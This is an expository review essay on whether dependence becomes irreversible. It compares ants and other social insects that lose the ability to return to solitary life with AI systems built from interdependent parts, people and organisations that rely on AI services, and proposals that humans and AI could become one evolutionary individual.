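Ants are a good test of the stricter threshold because workers' ability to reproduce varies widely between species. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) classified 546 species by which offspring workers are physically able to produce. Workers were completely sterile in 42 per cent of species, could produce only sons in 47 per cent, and could produce both sons and daughters in the remaining 11 per cent. Workers seldom use these abilities. In 95 per cent of the species with data, they had no offspring in a normal colony with a queen.

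The ant family tree suggests that workers lost the ability to reproduce sexually about 16 times and regained it about 5 times. Complete sterility evolved about 17 times and disappeared about 20 times. Turner and colleagues estimate a 59 per cent probability that workers of the earliest ants had full reproductive abilities, but plausible values range from less than 1 to 97 per cent.

Either possibility is a problem for Boomsma and Gawne. If the earliest workers could mate, something else kept ants social before workers lost that ability. If they could not, the living species with workers that mate have regained the ability, so the loss was not permanent. Boomsma and Gawne regard such changes as later modifications of a caste system, not as returns to an ancestral state. This lets them maintain that ants do not become solitary, but it weakens the claim that the loss of mating is what prevents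 it.

Large colonies seem to favour workers losing the ability to mate. A worker in a large colony has little chance of replacing a dead queen, so she loses less by becoming unable to mate. Using one method, Turner and colleagues found evidence that this loss in turn favoured larger colonies, which would make the process self-reinforcing, but they found no such effect using another method.

Several groups of ants have lost the queen caste, and their workers mate and produce the next generation. Chenoweth and colleagues point out that in many of these species every female can breed, yet none of the species has become solitary. The ants still share a nest and raise their young together, so losing the queens does not count as reversion. The loss shows that restoring the workers' ability to breed is not enough to break up a colony.

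Clonal raider ants have no queens, and workers produce daughters from unfertilised eggs, so they do not need to mate. The colony alternates between laying eggs and caring for larvae. Rockefeller University's *Ant study sheds light on the evolution of workers and queens* reports that larvae lower the adults' insulin, which switches off the adults' ovaries. Injecting adults with insulin activated their ovaries even with larvae nearby. A worker has the reproductive abilities to found a lineage by herself, but the species still lives in colonies.

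### Ants without workers

Some parasitic ants have lost their workers instead. A queen enters the colony of another species, and the host's workers feed her and her young, which all become queens or males. Turner and colleagues excluded these parasites from their analysis but compare them with contagious cancers, which have also left one cooperative group and now depend on another.

The parasites have reverted in one respect, since they no longer form colonies of their own, but they still depend on workers, and the host gains nothing in return. Boomsma and Gawne also deny that the parasites are reversals. They point to the myxozoans, parasitic relatives of jellyfish that have evolved very simple bodies without becoming single-celled.

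For an ant species to become solitary, mothers would have to feed their own young, and all the young would have to become breeders. Many founding queens can feed their own young, and the parasites have evolved broods that all become breeders, but no known species combines the two traits. One possible reason is that queens are usually larger than workers and need more food to raise. A founding queen's first brood consists of workers. If she had to raise new queens instead, she would spend longer foraging away from the nest, with nobody to guard it.

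### How few lineages the threshold rests on

To find out whether losing an ability prevents a return to solitary life, biologists need to compare the rates at which lineages become solitary before and after losing it. Counts alone would mislead, because older lineages with more branches have had more opportunities to return. Suppose, for illustration, that the branches of social sweat bees add up to 1,200 million years. Twelve returns to solitary life would then be one per 100 million years. If the branches of the ant family tree added up to 10,000 million years, the same rate would predict about 100 solitary lineages. There are none, and chance would be unlikely to explain so large a difference.

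We cannot tell from ants alone why they rarely or never return to solitary life. The more than 11,000 ant species inherited permanent workers, open nurseries and colony life from shared ancestors, so they are not 11,000 separate tests of which feature matters. The evidence for Boomsma and Gawne's threshold comes from about four independent lineages. If something unrelated to castes prevented return in half of all social lineages, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four had it.

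Stingless bees help separate two of the possible causes, because their workers cannot mate but still raise young in sealed cells stocked with food, as sweat bees do. The ages below come from Kocher and Paxton and from Chenoweth and colleagues.

| Lineage | Can helpers mate? | Where the young grow | Social for (million years) | Returns to solitary life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweat bees | Yes | Sealed cells | About 20–35 | About 12 |
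| Allodapine bees | Yes, in virtually all species | Open tunnels | At least 40 | None known |
| Ants | In about a tenth of species | Open chambers | About 120 | None known |
| Stingless bees | No | Sealed cells | At least 58 | None known |

Stingless bees have stayed social without open nurseries, and allodapines have done so without permanent workers, so neither feature can explain both cases. Either might be enough by itself, but the table has only one lineage for each combination. Stingless bees also start new colonies in swarms, so their queens' inability to start a nest alone could be what actually prevents a return to solitary life.

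Chenoweth and colleagues predict that lineages can become solitary even after specialised castes evolve, provided that a breeder can manage alone. Some gall-forming thrips and aphids have already lost their soldier castes, and their social nesting with them, so a physically distinct caste does not always prevent a return to solitary life. But soldiers mainly defend the colony, and these insects' breeders could still reproduce without them. These cases therefore do not show whether a lineage can return to solitary life when its breeders need workers to feed their young.

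## AI systems built from interdependent parts

The insect comparisons rest on a few lineages whose evolution nobody can repeat, but engineers can take an AI system apart, measure how much worse it works, put it back together and try again. Many current systems consist of parts that developers trained or tuned together, such as the layers of a neural network, several cooperating models, or a model and the software that runs it.

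The two types of ratcheting apply only loosely to AI systems built from interdependent parts, because the parts do not reproduce and developers decide which ones to keep. The closest match to type 1 is a part that works well with its partners but works worse alone than a similar part that never had partners. The closest match to type 2 is a drop in the chance that anyone can build a working separate version of a part, for example because the training data are gone.

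### Early evidence of parts fitted to each other

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and training adjusts the numerical weights in all of them together. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 categories. They then froze the first few layers, replaced the rest with untrained ones, and trained those on the same photographs. The task and data had not changed, so any drop in performance had to come from separating layers that had been trained together.

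Cutting the network after the first or second layer did no harm, but cutting it after any layer from the third to the sixth made it less accurate, most of all after the fourth and fifth. Yosinski and colleagues concluded that neighbouring layers in the middle had become fitted to each other in a way that the upper layers could not relearn by themselves. Retraining the layers on both sides of the cut restored the accuracy.

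*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar problem in whole products, which it sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a model is trained on a measurement that is always slightly too high, it learns to compensate, so correcting the measurement later makes its predictions worse. The correction does harm because the other part has adapted to the old arrangement, much as when two long-paired proteins are separated.

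Engineers can also train a second model to correct the first, and a third to correct the second. Improving the first model may then make the product worse, a problem Sculley and colleagues called an improvement deadlock. They described entrenchment clearly, but they drew on engineering experience at Google and didn't measure how often it happens.

### Removing layers from language models

Today's language models have dozens of layers with the same basic design, so researchers can delete one and run the rest. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Deleting one layer of the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B raised perplexity by between 2.5 and 73.9 per cent, depending on the layer.

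Deleting several layers together can also do more damage than the sum of deleting each one alone. In the older GPT-2-Medium, deleting each of three layers separately raised perplexity by 5.1, 5.4 and 6.5 per cent, a total of 17 per cent, but deleting all three together raised it by 22.3 per cent. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) found the same pattern for neighbouring layers. One possible reason is that nearby layers do similar work, so one can partly compensate when another is removed, but the evidence clearly supported this in only two of the four models tested.

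Brief retraining of Qwen3-8B recovered 48 to 60 per cent of the loss that Garcia measured. How much a model recovers depends heavily on the task. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed layers from several models and retrained the rest on answers written by the intact originals. One Llama model kept about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but its performance on school mathematics problems was much harder to recover. Its score on them fell from 79.3 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and retraining on similar problems raised it only to 51.5 per cent. Qwen's score fell from 89.4 to 2.1 per cent and recovered to 65.2, while Mistral's, which started at 46.1, recovered only to 11.3.

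Most of these experiments used a single graphics processor and modest amounts of data, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full repair is impossible. They also tested a model that had lost half its layers and then received further training on about 94 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Its mathematics score was still only about half the original's.

Deleting a layer shows how much the rest of the network depends on it, but does not test reversion, because a layer has never worked alone. It also shows how far repair depends on resources that only some developers have. For instance, the retraining data came from the intact model, so a developer who had kept only the shortened version could not have produced that data.

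### Agents trained as a team

Cooperating agents are a better test of type 1, because each usually starts as a language model that can work by itself. In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a small model to plan routes across a grid. One wrote and ran code to find a route, and the other checked the result and chose the moves.

After training together, the pair solved 96 per cent of the problems. When the researchers swapped the two agents' roles, the pair solved 6 per cent, about as many as one untrained copy working alone (5 per cent). Two agents trained separately solved 11 and 14.5 per cent alone, and only 16 per cent when combined.

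The swap shows that the agents had specialised, but it gave each agent a job it had not practised. To find type 1 ratcheting, researchers would have to test whether each jointly trained agent performs worse on its own than agents that trained alone. The swap experiment did not include this comparison.

In the main experiment, a single model that learned both roles did almost as well as two specialists, solving 96 per cent of the problems against their 97 per cent. The specialists' advantage was larger in programming, at about 3 points on average. Developers can therefore sometimes avoid building systems from parts that cannot replace each other, with little loss of performance.

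Replacing one model in a trained team can lower the team's performance, even if the replacement is more capable. In *TeamTR* (2026), researchers replaced the smallest model in a team of three with a newer one about five times its size. The team's score on a mathematics contest immediately fell by 18 per cent, then recovered gradually with further training. Most of the drop disappeared when the researchers first adjusted the replacement on 500 examples of the team's work. The team with the adjusted replacement also ended up with better scores than one retrained from scratch on the same budget.

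Preliminary evidence suggests that models that have not trained together mix more easily. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put two different language models on the same teams in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The mixed teams scored between the teams using only one of the models. Older game-playing agents that learned by practising with copies of themselves did much worse with unfamiliar partners. The dependence seems to come from training with particular partners, and working in a team is not enough to produce it.

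### A model and its tools

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and feedback. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to fix software bugs while a second model kept adding and revising its tools. They compared the first model with one trained with only basic tools, and tested both models with and without the additions. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed in three sets of tasks.

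| Tools in training | Tools in the test | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Basic | 52.2 | 28.0 | 34.6 |
| Basic | Basic and added | 54.2 | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| Basic and added | Basic | 52.8 | 29.6 | 35.0 |
| Basic and added | Basic and added | 57.6 | 37.3 | 39.7 |

Removing the added tools from the model trained with them lowered its scores by 4.7 to 7.7 points, but it still did no worse than the model that had never had them. It had learned to use the tools better and had not measurably lost the ability to work without them, so this is not type 1 ratcheting. The researchers trained each version only once, so the small differences between the first and third rows could be due to chance.

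The model could also be replaced. Tang and colleagues saved the final set of tools and trained a new model with it from the same starting point as the first. The new model scored within one point of the original on all three sets of tasks.

Many pairings are looser still. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used harnesses. Changing the harness typically altered the outcome on 13 per cent of 45 difficult tasks, but so did running the same harness again. There were exceptions. For example, one harness was 8 to 9 points behind with one model and 14 points ahead of a rival with another. Liu and Han also cite experiments by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), in which models that had received extra training on one harness lost up to 29 points in another. Models without that training lost far less. The larger loss would resemble type 1 only if the tuned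 model did worse in the new harness than the untuned one, and we can't tell whether it did from the size of the loss alone.

### Updates that break the software around a model

Companies also build software around models they do not control. When a provider replaces a model, the average score can hide many changes in performance on individual questions. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 test questions, 50 times each. In each comparison between models, the success rate reliably differed on between 12 and 24 per cent of the questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score on instruction-following questions rose by 1.9 points, but results got reliably worse on 8.3 per cent of them.

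Some of these changes could break software that expects an exact format, even when a human reader would accept the answer. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored small differences in format.

Software can also come to rely on model behaviour that nobody asked for. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) found that, after an update, models were almost twice as likely to get much worse at meeting a requirement if developers had left it out of their instructions. One update to GPT-4o, for example, made it 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

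Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied what developers did when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut down older models. An estimated 82 per cent of the code changes that replaced a retired model came after the shutdown date. Not all of the affected software had visibly broken, but some had failed without anyone noticing, including a program for identifying breeds that returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

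The repair was usually small. Programs that only sent instructions to a model needed a median of 6 added lines of code. Programs built on a fine-tuned model, which has extra training for a particular job, needed a median of 693 lines because that training did not carry over to the new model. The second median comes from only 62 cases, but other programs with more complex connections to a model also needed larger repairs.

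Lines of code don't measure the time spent on testing. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), the company Tursio took a couple of months to adapt its instructions to a new model the first time. A fixed set of tests later cut this to a couple of weeks.

Careful replacement can even improve a product. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service that handled 5.3 million chats a month. The company judged candidates against the old model's answers. Two failed because they could not keep to the required output format, but the instructions written for the old model worked surprisingly well with most of the others. The company chose two replacements that matched or exceeded the old model's quality at a lower cost.

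### Why going back is easier than in evolution

A developer who has saved a model's weights can restore the old model exactly, however long its successors have been in use, because the saved copy does not decay. Evolution has no stored copy of an ancestor to return to, and Dollo thought this kind of return was impossible for organisms.

Developers can also change several parts at once. A mutation that takes an animal cell one step closer to independence may kill the animal before the next step can occur. Developers can let a system work badly for weeks while they retrain both halves, as Yosinski and colleagues did, and release it only when it works. They can also test a part by itself beforehand and look for the connections that cause problems.

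Developers can also design parts to work with a wider range of partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) describes a training method that prepares agents for partners that behave unexpectedly. When the researchers paired models of different sizes that had not trained together, the method raised their joint accuracy on mathematics problems by up to 19.27 per cent compared with ordinary training. Natural selection would favour such flexibility only if organisms often met new partners, but a developer can train for it before it is needed.

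### When the way back is closed

A saved copy of a retired AI model is useful only to those who can run it. The retired models that Kim studied all ran on the providers' computers, so developers who had built software on them could not keep using them after the shutdown. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, so it could bring them back, but this does not keep the service running for customers.

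The rest of the system may also have changed since the old model was replaced. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how well documents match a search. After a successful upgrade, going back to the older model could cause more losses than the upgrade had. Xu and Wu's results show how this can happen. On difficult mathematics questions, GPT-5.5 did reliably better than GPT-5.4 on 17 per cent and reliably worse on 6 per cent. A company that went back would recover the 6 per cent but lose the 17 per cent, which its customers might by then expect. The old model would work as well as it did before, like a revertant that lives alone as well as its ancestors did but now faces better competitors.

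Sometimes nobody knows what has adapted to a model's current version. Sculley and colleagues warned of "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its maintainers' knowledge. Restoring an old version could break these programs just as an upgrade could. Running the old and new versions side by side avoids this for a time, but someone has to maintain both, and the old one gradually goes out of date.

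If no usable copy of a separate part exists, developers have to rebuild it, and something like type 2 ratcheting could occur. Suppose rebuilding requires the training data, the code and an employee who understands both. If each has a 90 per cent chance of remaining available each year, independently of the others, the chance that all three remain after five years is 0.9^15, or about 21 per cent. The current system could work perfectly throughout, so nobody would have a reason to notice the loss. Experiments on swapping parts cannot measure this risk, because the researchers still have the data, the code and the original models.

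## People and organisations that rely on AI services

People who use an AI service are in much the same position as developers whose software runs on a provider's model, because the provider can withdraw what they rely on. Withdrawal is also the best test of dependence, and it allows two comparisons. Comparing someone's work with and without the service shows how much the service helps. Comparing their unaided work with their work before they had the service, or with the work of similar people who never had it, shows whether using it has made them less able to work without it.

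Someone who slows down without AI may still work as well as they did before they had it. A loss resembles type 1 ratcheting only if they now work worse without AI than they did before they had it.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how well doctors at four Polish centres worked without this software after they had started using it regularly.

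The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced and 648 in the three months after. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients instead of 145.

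The study was not randomised, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or something else at the centres may have changed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for known differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones. The doctors were also still using AI in other examinations during those months, so they may have grown used to its prompts and searched less carefully when it was off. That habit might fade quickly if the software were removed permanently.

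In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the full removal of AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the percentage of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide.

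| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |
| Six experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. However, the experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. The trial could also have missed a moderate loss. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with a true fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

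Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been a temporary effect of using AI in other examinations. That would explain both results, but neither study followed the same doctors through a drop and a recovery. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide some loss of skill.

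### Practice that AI replaced

Randomised trials give clearer evidence about people who are still learning or practising a task. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had lost the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, compared with 74 per cent and 11 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout.

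Part of that gap may have come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this test by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 people, instead excluded participants based on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent but remained statistically significant. The difference in skipped problems was no longer significant.

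How people used the assistant seemed to affect how well they did later. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who had worked alone. People chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their starting scores were similar.

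These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants weren't paid more for correct answers. The results show that people who let AI do the work miss the benefit of practice and may try less hard immediately afterwards, but not that they lose skills they already had. Liu and colleagues also cite longer studies with similar results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that secondary-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm. Barcaui (2025) found lasting losses among undergraduates.

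Other results are mixed. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library, while Karny and colleagues (2024) detected no later loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Those who asked may have been weaker to begin with.

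Some trainees may even learn more with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. The study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so other differences between them could explain the result. The AI also did less of the trainee's work than a chatbot that solves a student's whole fraction problem, because it marked polyps on the screen and left the rest of the examination to the doctor.

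### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy provided a much larger test in 2023, when it banned ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using the public activity of 88,022 people on GitHub, a site for sharing code. During the ban, the Italians' output fell by 6.4 per cent relative to the others, and their use of new programming languages by 8.4 per cent.

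Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) had earlier compared the four days before the same ban with the four days after it began, and found no significant overall effect. Less experienced developers even produced more and better work without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues think four days is too short to judge, because software projects go through longer cycles of design, coding and testing.

A fall of 6.4 per cent means the developers could still do most of their work. It is also the first kind of comparison, between work with and without the service. To find out whether the Italians had become less able to work alone, the researchers would have had to compare the developers' output during the ban with their output before ChatGPT existed. The service was only a few months old, so developers had had little time to lose skills or reorganise their work around it.

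### Developers who would rather not work without AI

By 2026, some developers were unwilling to give up AI even for an experiment. In an early 2025 trial, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had randomly allowed or forbidden AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them faster.

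METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part rather than do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed also said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

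Pay probably contributed, because METR had cut it from $150 to $50 an hour. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If that developer could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, METR's lower rate would cost them $100 in lost earnings on the aided task and $1,000 on the unaided one. At the old rate, they would earn more at METR either way. A person who is as skilled as ever can therefore refuse to work without AI simply because doing so wastes time.

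Habit and enjoyment also mattered. Another developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Developers who dislike working without AI may still be able to do it. Those in the study had a median of ten years' experience, and METR did not test whether their unaided work had become slower or worse. A test would require giving them fixed tasks without AI and comparing the results with their own earlier work or that of developers who had never adopted it.

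METR estimated that tasks took the ten returning developers 18 per cent less time with AI, though the data were also compatible with no improvement. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because developers had held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

In a smaller study, some people did doubt their own ability. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten heavy users in South Korea who spent four working days without language models at the researchers' request. The users postponed tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. One student had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and did not think it was possible. But some participants found that asking a colleague helped more than asking a model, and several understood their own work better. The researchers had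 chosen people who scored highly on a questionnaire about dependence, so these reactions may not be typical.

### How GPT-4o left, returned and left again

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, reported that OpenAI gave no notice period and that many users complained. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would return for subscribers. By 12 August, all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

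In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 13 per cent described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27 per cent described an emotional attachment to it. Many people also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how common their feelings were.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had more of the warmth people had liked, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

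The number of people this represents is uncertain. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put it at about 100,000, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. An article on MEXC gave 800,000, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI did not say which total it had used. The percentage understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because free users had lost access to it in August.

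This time the removal went ahead despite renewed protests. Some users tried to build their own versions through the API, the service that gives software access to OpenAI's models, where GPT-4o was still available. OpenAI has since given three months' notice that it will shut down the remaining standard text versions there on 14 January 2027. In October, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that supporters were still campaigning and had asked OpenAI to release the model's weights so that they could run it themselves.

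The first protest delayed the removal of GPT-4o by about six months. In that time, most users moved to newer models, so OpenAI had less to lose by withdrawing the old one. The remaining users still needed OpenAI to keep running GPT-4o, but the dependence was largely one-sided because OpenAI did not need them.

Users lost one model but kept the rest of ChatGPT, so the case is little evidence of whether they could manage without AI. People can also become attached to a replacement. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, November 2026) described similar complaints about the retirement of a much newer model.

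### An organisation that changed its supplier

The US Department of Defense was using Claude in its working systems when, in early March 2026, it declared the model's developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over limits on military use. It set a six-month deadline for removing Anthropic's products. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that staff could swap one model for another in minutes, but retraining the people who relied on Claude would take much longer.

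Certification also made Claude harder to replace. A contractor told Air Force Times that approving the changed systems could take months (*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude*, 2026). Some military users delayed the switch, and others prepared to return to Claude in case the dispute ended.

The US Department of Defense stopped using Claude by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report based on the BBC's coverage. The department had planned to finish by the end of August, and the report attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. OpenAI and Google were among the companies that replaced Anthropic.

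The removal therefore took about seven months, even for an organisation with plenty of money and other suppliers ready to step in. The department still used AI afterwards, much as the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* still needed iron–sulphur clusters after losing their mitochondria.

### Skills that fade and skills nobody learned

An organisation that wanted to return work to people might find that its staff's skills have faded, that newcomers never learned them, that the staff and fallback systems are gone, or that rivals are still using AI. Each of these barriers takes a different amount of time to overcome.

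Faded skills are probably the quickest to restore, because people who once did a job well usually need less practice than beginners. If Pedersen and colleagues are right about the Polish doctors, part of the loss might disappear soon after the doctors lose access to the AI. None of these studies measured how long recovery takes, which could depend on how many years a person had gone without practice.

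Newcomers who have only worked with AI would need more training to work without it. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that doctors need to perform about 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to detect adenomas adequately. A trainee who performed 250 a year would take more than two years to reach the higher number. The need for retraining can grow even if nobody's skills fade, because experienced workers retire and are replaced by people who never learned to work without AI. Tests of experienced staff would not detect this change.

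### Staff and systems that are gone

After an organisation dismisses the people who did a job, how quickly it can recover depends on how many of its remaining workers can teach that job. Suppose each skilled worker can train three others every six months, and the organisation needs 100. Starting with ten, it would have 40 after six months and 160 after a year. Starting with one, it would need two years. With none, it would have to hire from outside, which might be impossible if its competitors had dismissed the same kind of worker.

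Old software, paper records and agreements with other companies may also be missing. An organisation could keep some of these in reserve and practise using them, but this costs money every year and brings no visible benefit while the AI works. Unused genes decay for a similar reason, because natural selection does not preserve a gene that brings no current benefit.

Providers' notice periods are short by comparison. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model from its API, though it gave only three months for the last text versions of GPT-4o. Six months may be enough to adapt a program to another model, but it would not be enough to train a new generation of doctors or rebuild a department.

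### Rivals who keep using AI

An organisation might keep all its skills and staff and still not be able to afford to stop using AI. If AI lowers its rivals' costs by 10 per cent, an organisation that stops using it has to match their prices despite its higher costs, or offer something customers will pay more for. Allodapine bees are in a similar position because they can nest alone but do better in groups. Some participants in the study by Oh and colleagues also felt competitive pressure to use language models. One had once thought of using them as cheating but now thought that people who avoided them were the only ones losing out.

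The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a technology's advantage can grow with use. In his model, people arrive in random order and choose between two technologies, A and B. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Someone who prefers B by an amount d will still choose A once A's lead exceeds d/r users, where r is the value each additional user adds to a technology. With d = 10 and r = 0.1, the lead has to exceed 100 users. If A's lead is large enough to win over everyone who prefers B, all later arrivals choose A, even if B would have been better with the same number of users.

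Working without AI could lose value in this way as fewer people do it. Burtch and colleagues (2024), cited by Bonabi and colleagues, found that people asked fewer questions on Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another, after ChatGPT appeared. A developer who gave up AI would therefore find fewer recent answers there. Meanwhile, AI services may become more useful as companies build more tools for them.

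Arthur's model overstates how permanent the result would be for AI, because its adopters choose once and never reconsider. Organisations can change their minds, and a large rise in the price of AI could remove the advantage of using it. But retraining inside one company would not remove the disadvantage of giving up AI while its rivals still benefited from it. A rule that applied to all of them could remove that disadvantage almost at once. Italy's ban affected every developer in the country but did not stop competitors abroad.

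### Companies that returned work to people

Competition can also push companies back towards human workers if customers dislike what AI provides. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again, while continuing to use AI. The same year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed a decision to cut 45 jobs, which it had made after introducing an AI system to answer calls.

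Both companies changed course within about two years, when many people still knew how to do the work. Customer-service agents also take far less time to train than doctors.

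## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

Some biologists have asked whether people and AI could become parts of a single evolving unit, as the two partners in the first eukaryotic cell did. This would go beyond dependence. A company may be unable to give up an AI service, but its staff can still have children if the AI stops working, and its supplier can still train a new model if the company closes.

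The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has written three papers developing the idea that humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), he distinguished changes in how information passes between generations from changes that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. New technology can easily change how information is passed on without creating such a unit. To show what creating one would take, Rainey imagined a society whose institutions give every child an AI system derived from the ones the child's parents used.

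*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) describes AI as a scaffold. An AI system that never reproduces could still change the conditions in which people live and have children, making selection more likely to act on people and AI together.

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) then asked where the parts of a new individual come from. Most accounts of transitions begin with separate lineages that join. In an autogenic transition, a lineage instead makes a new component and later absorbs it into how it reproduces. AI could be such a component because people build it. Rainey thinks people might not notice such a transition because they would still regard AI as their tool.

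Biology has only partial precedents for such a union. Contagious cancers began inside animals and became separate lineages, but they harm their hosts instead of joining them. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited simple groups became, under the right conditions, the founders of new groups. Similar cells arise in *Pseudomonas* mats, where they both exploit the group and revert to living alone. A cell that could have left for good can therefore become a stage in the group's life cycle. But those groups consist of close relatives, so we can learn little from the experiments about a union between a person and a computer program.

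Rainey describes three routes by which AI might become part of a human lineage.

| Route | How people and AI are connected | Do human–AI composites reproduce? |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent AI | AI systems that do not reproduce shape the conditions in which people live | No |
| Replicating AI | AI lineages that reproduce by themselves form lasting partnerships with people | Yes, if the partners become reliably coupled |
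| Inherited AI | Parents pass their AI systems on to their children | Yes, if each child's system resembles its parents' |

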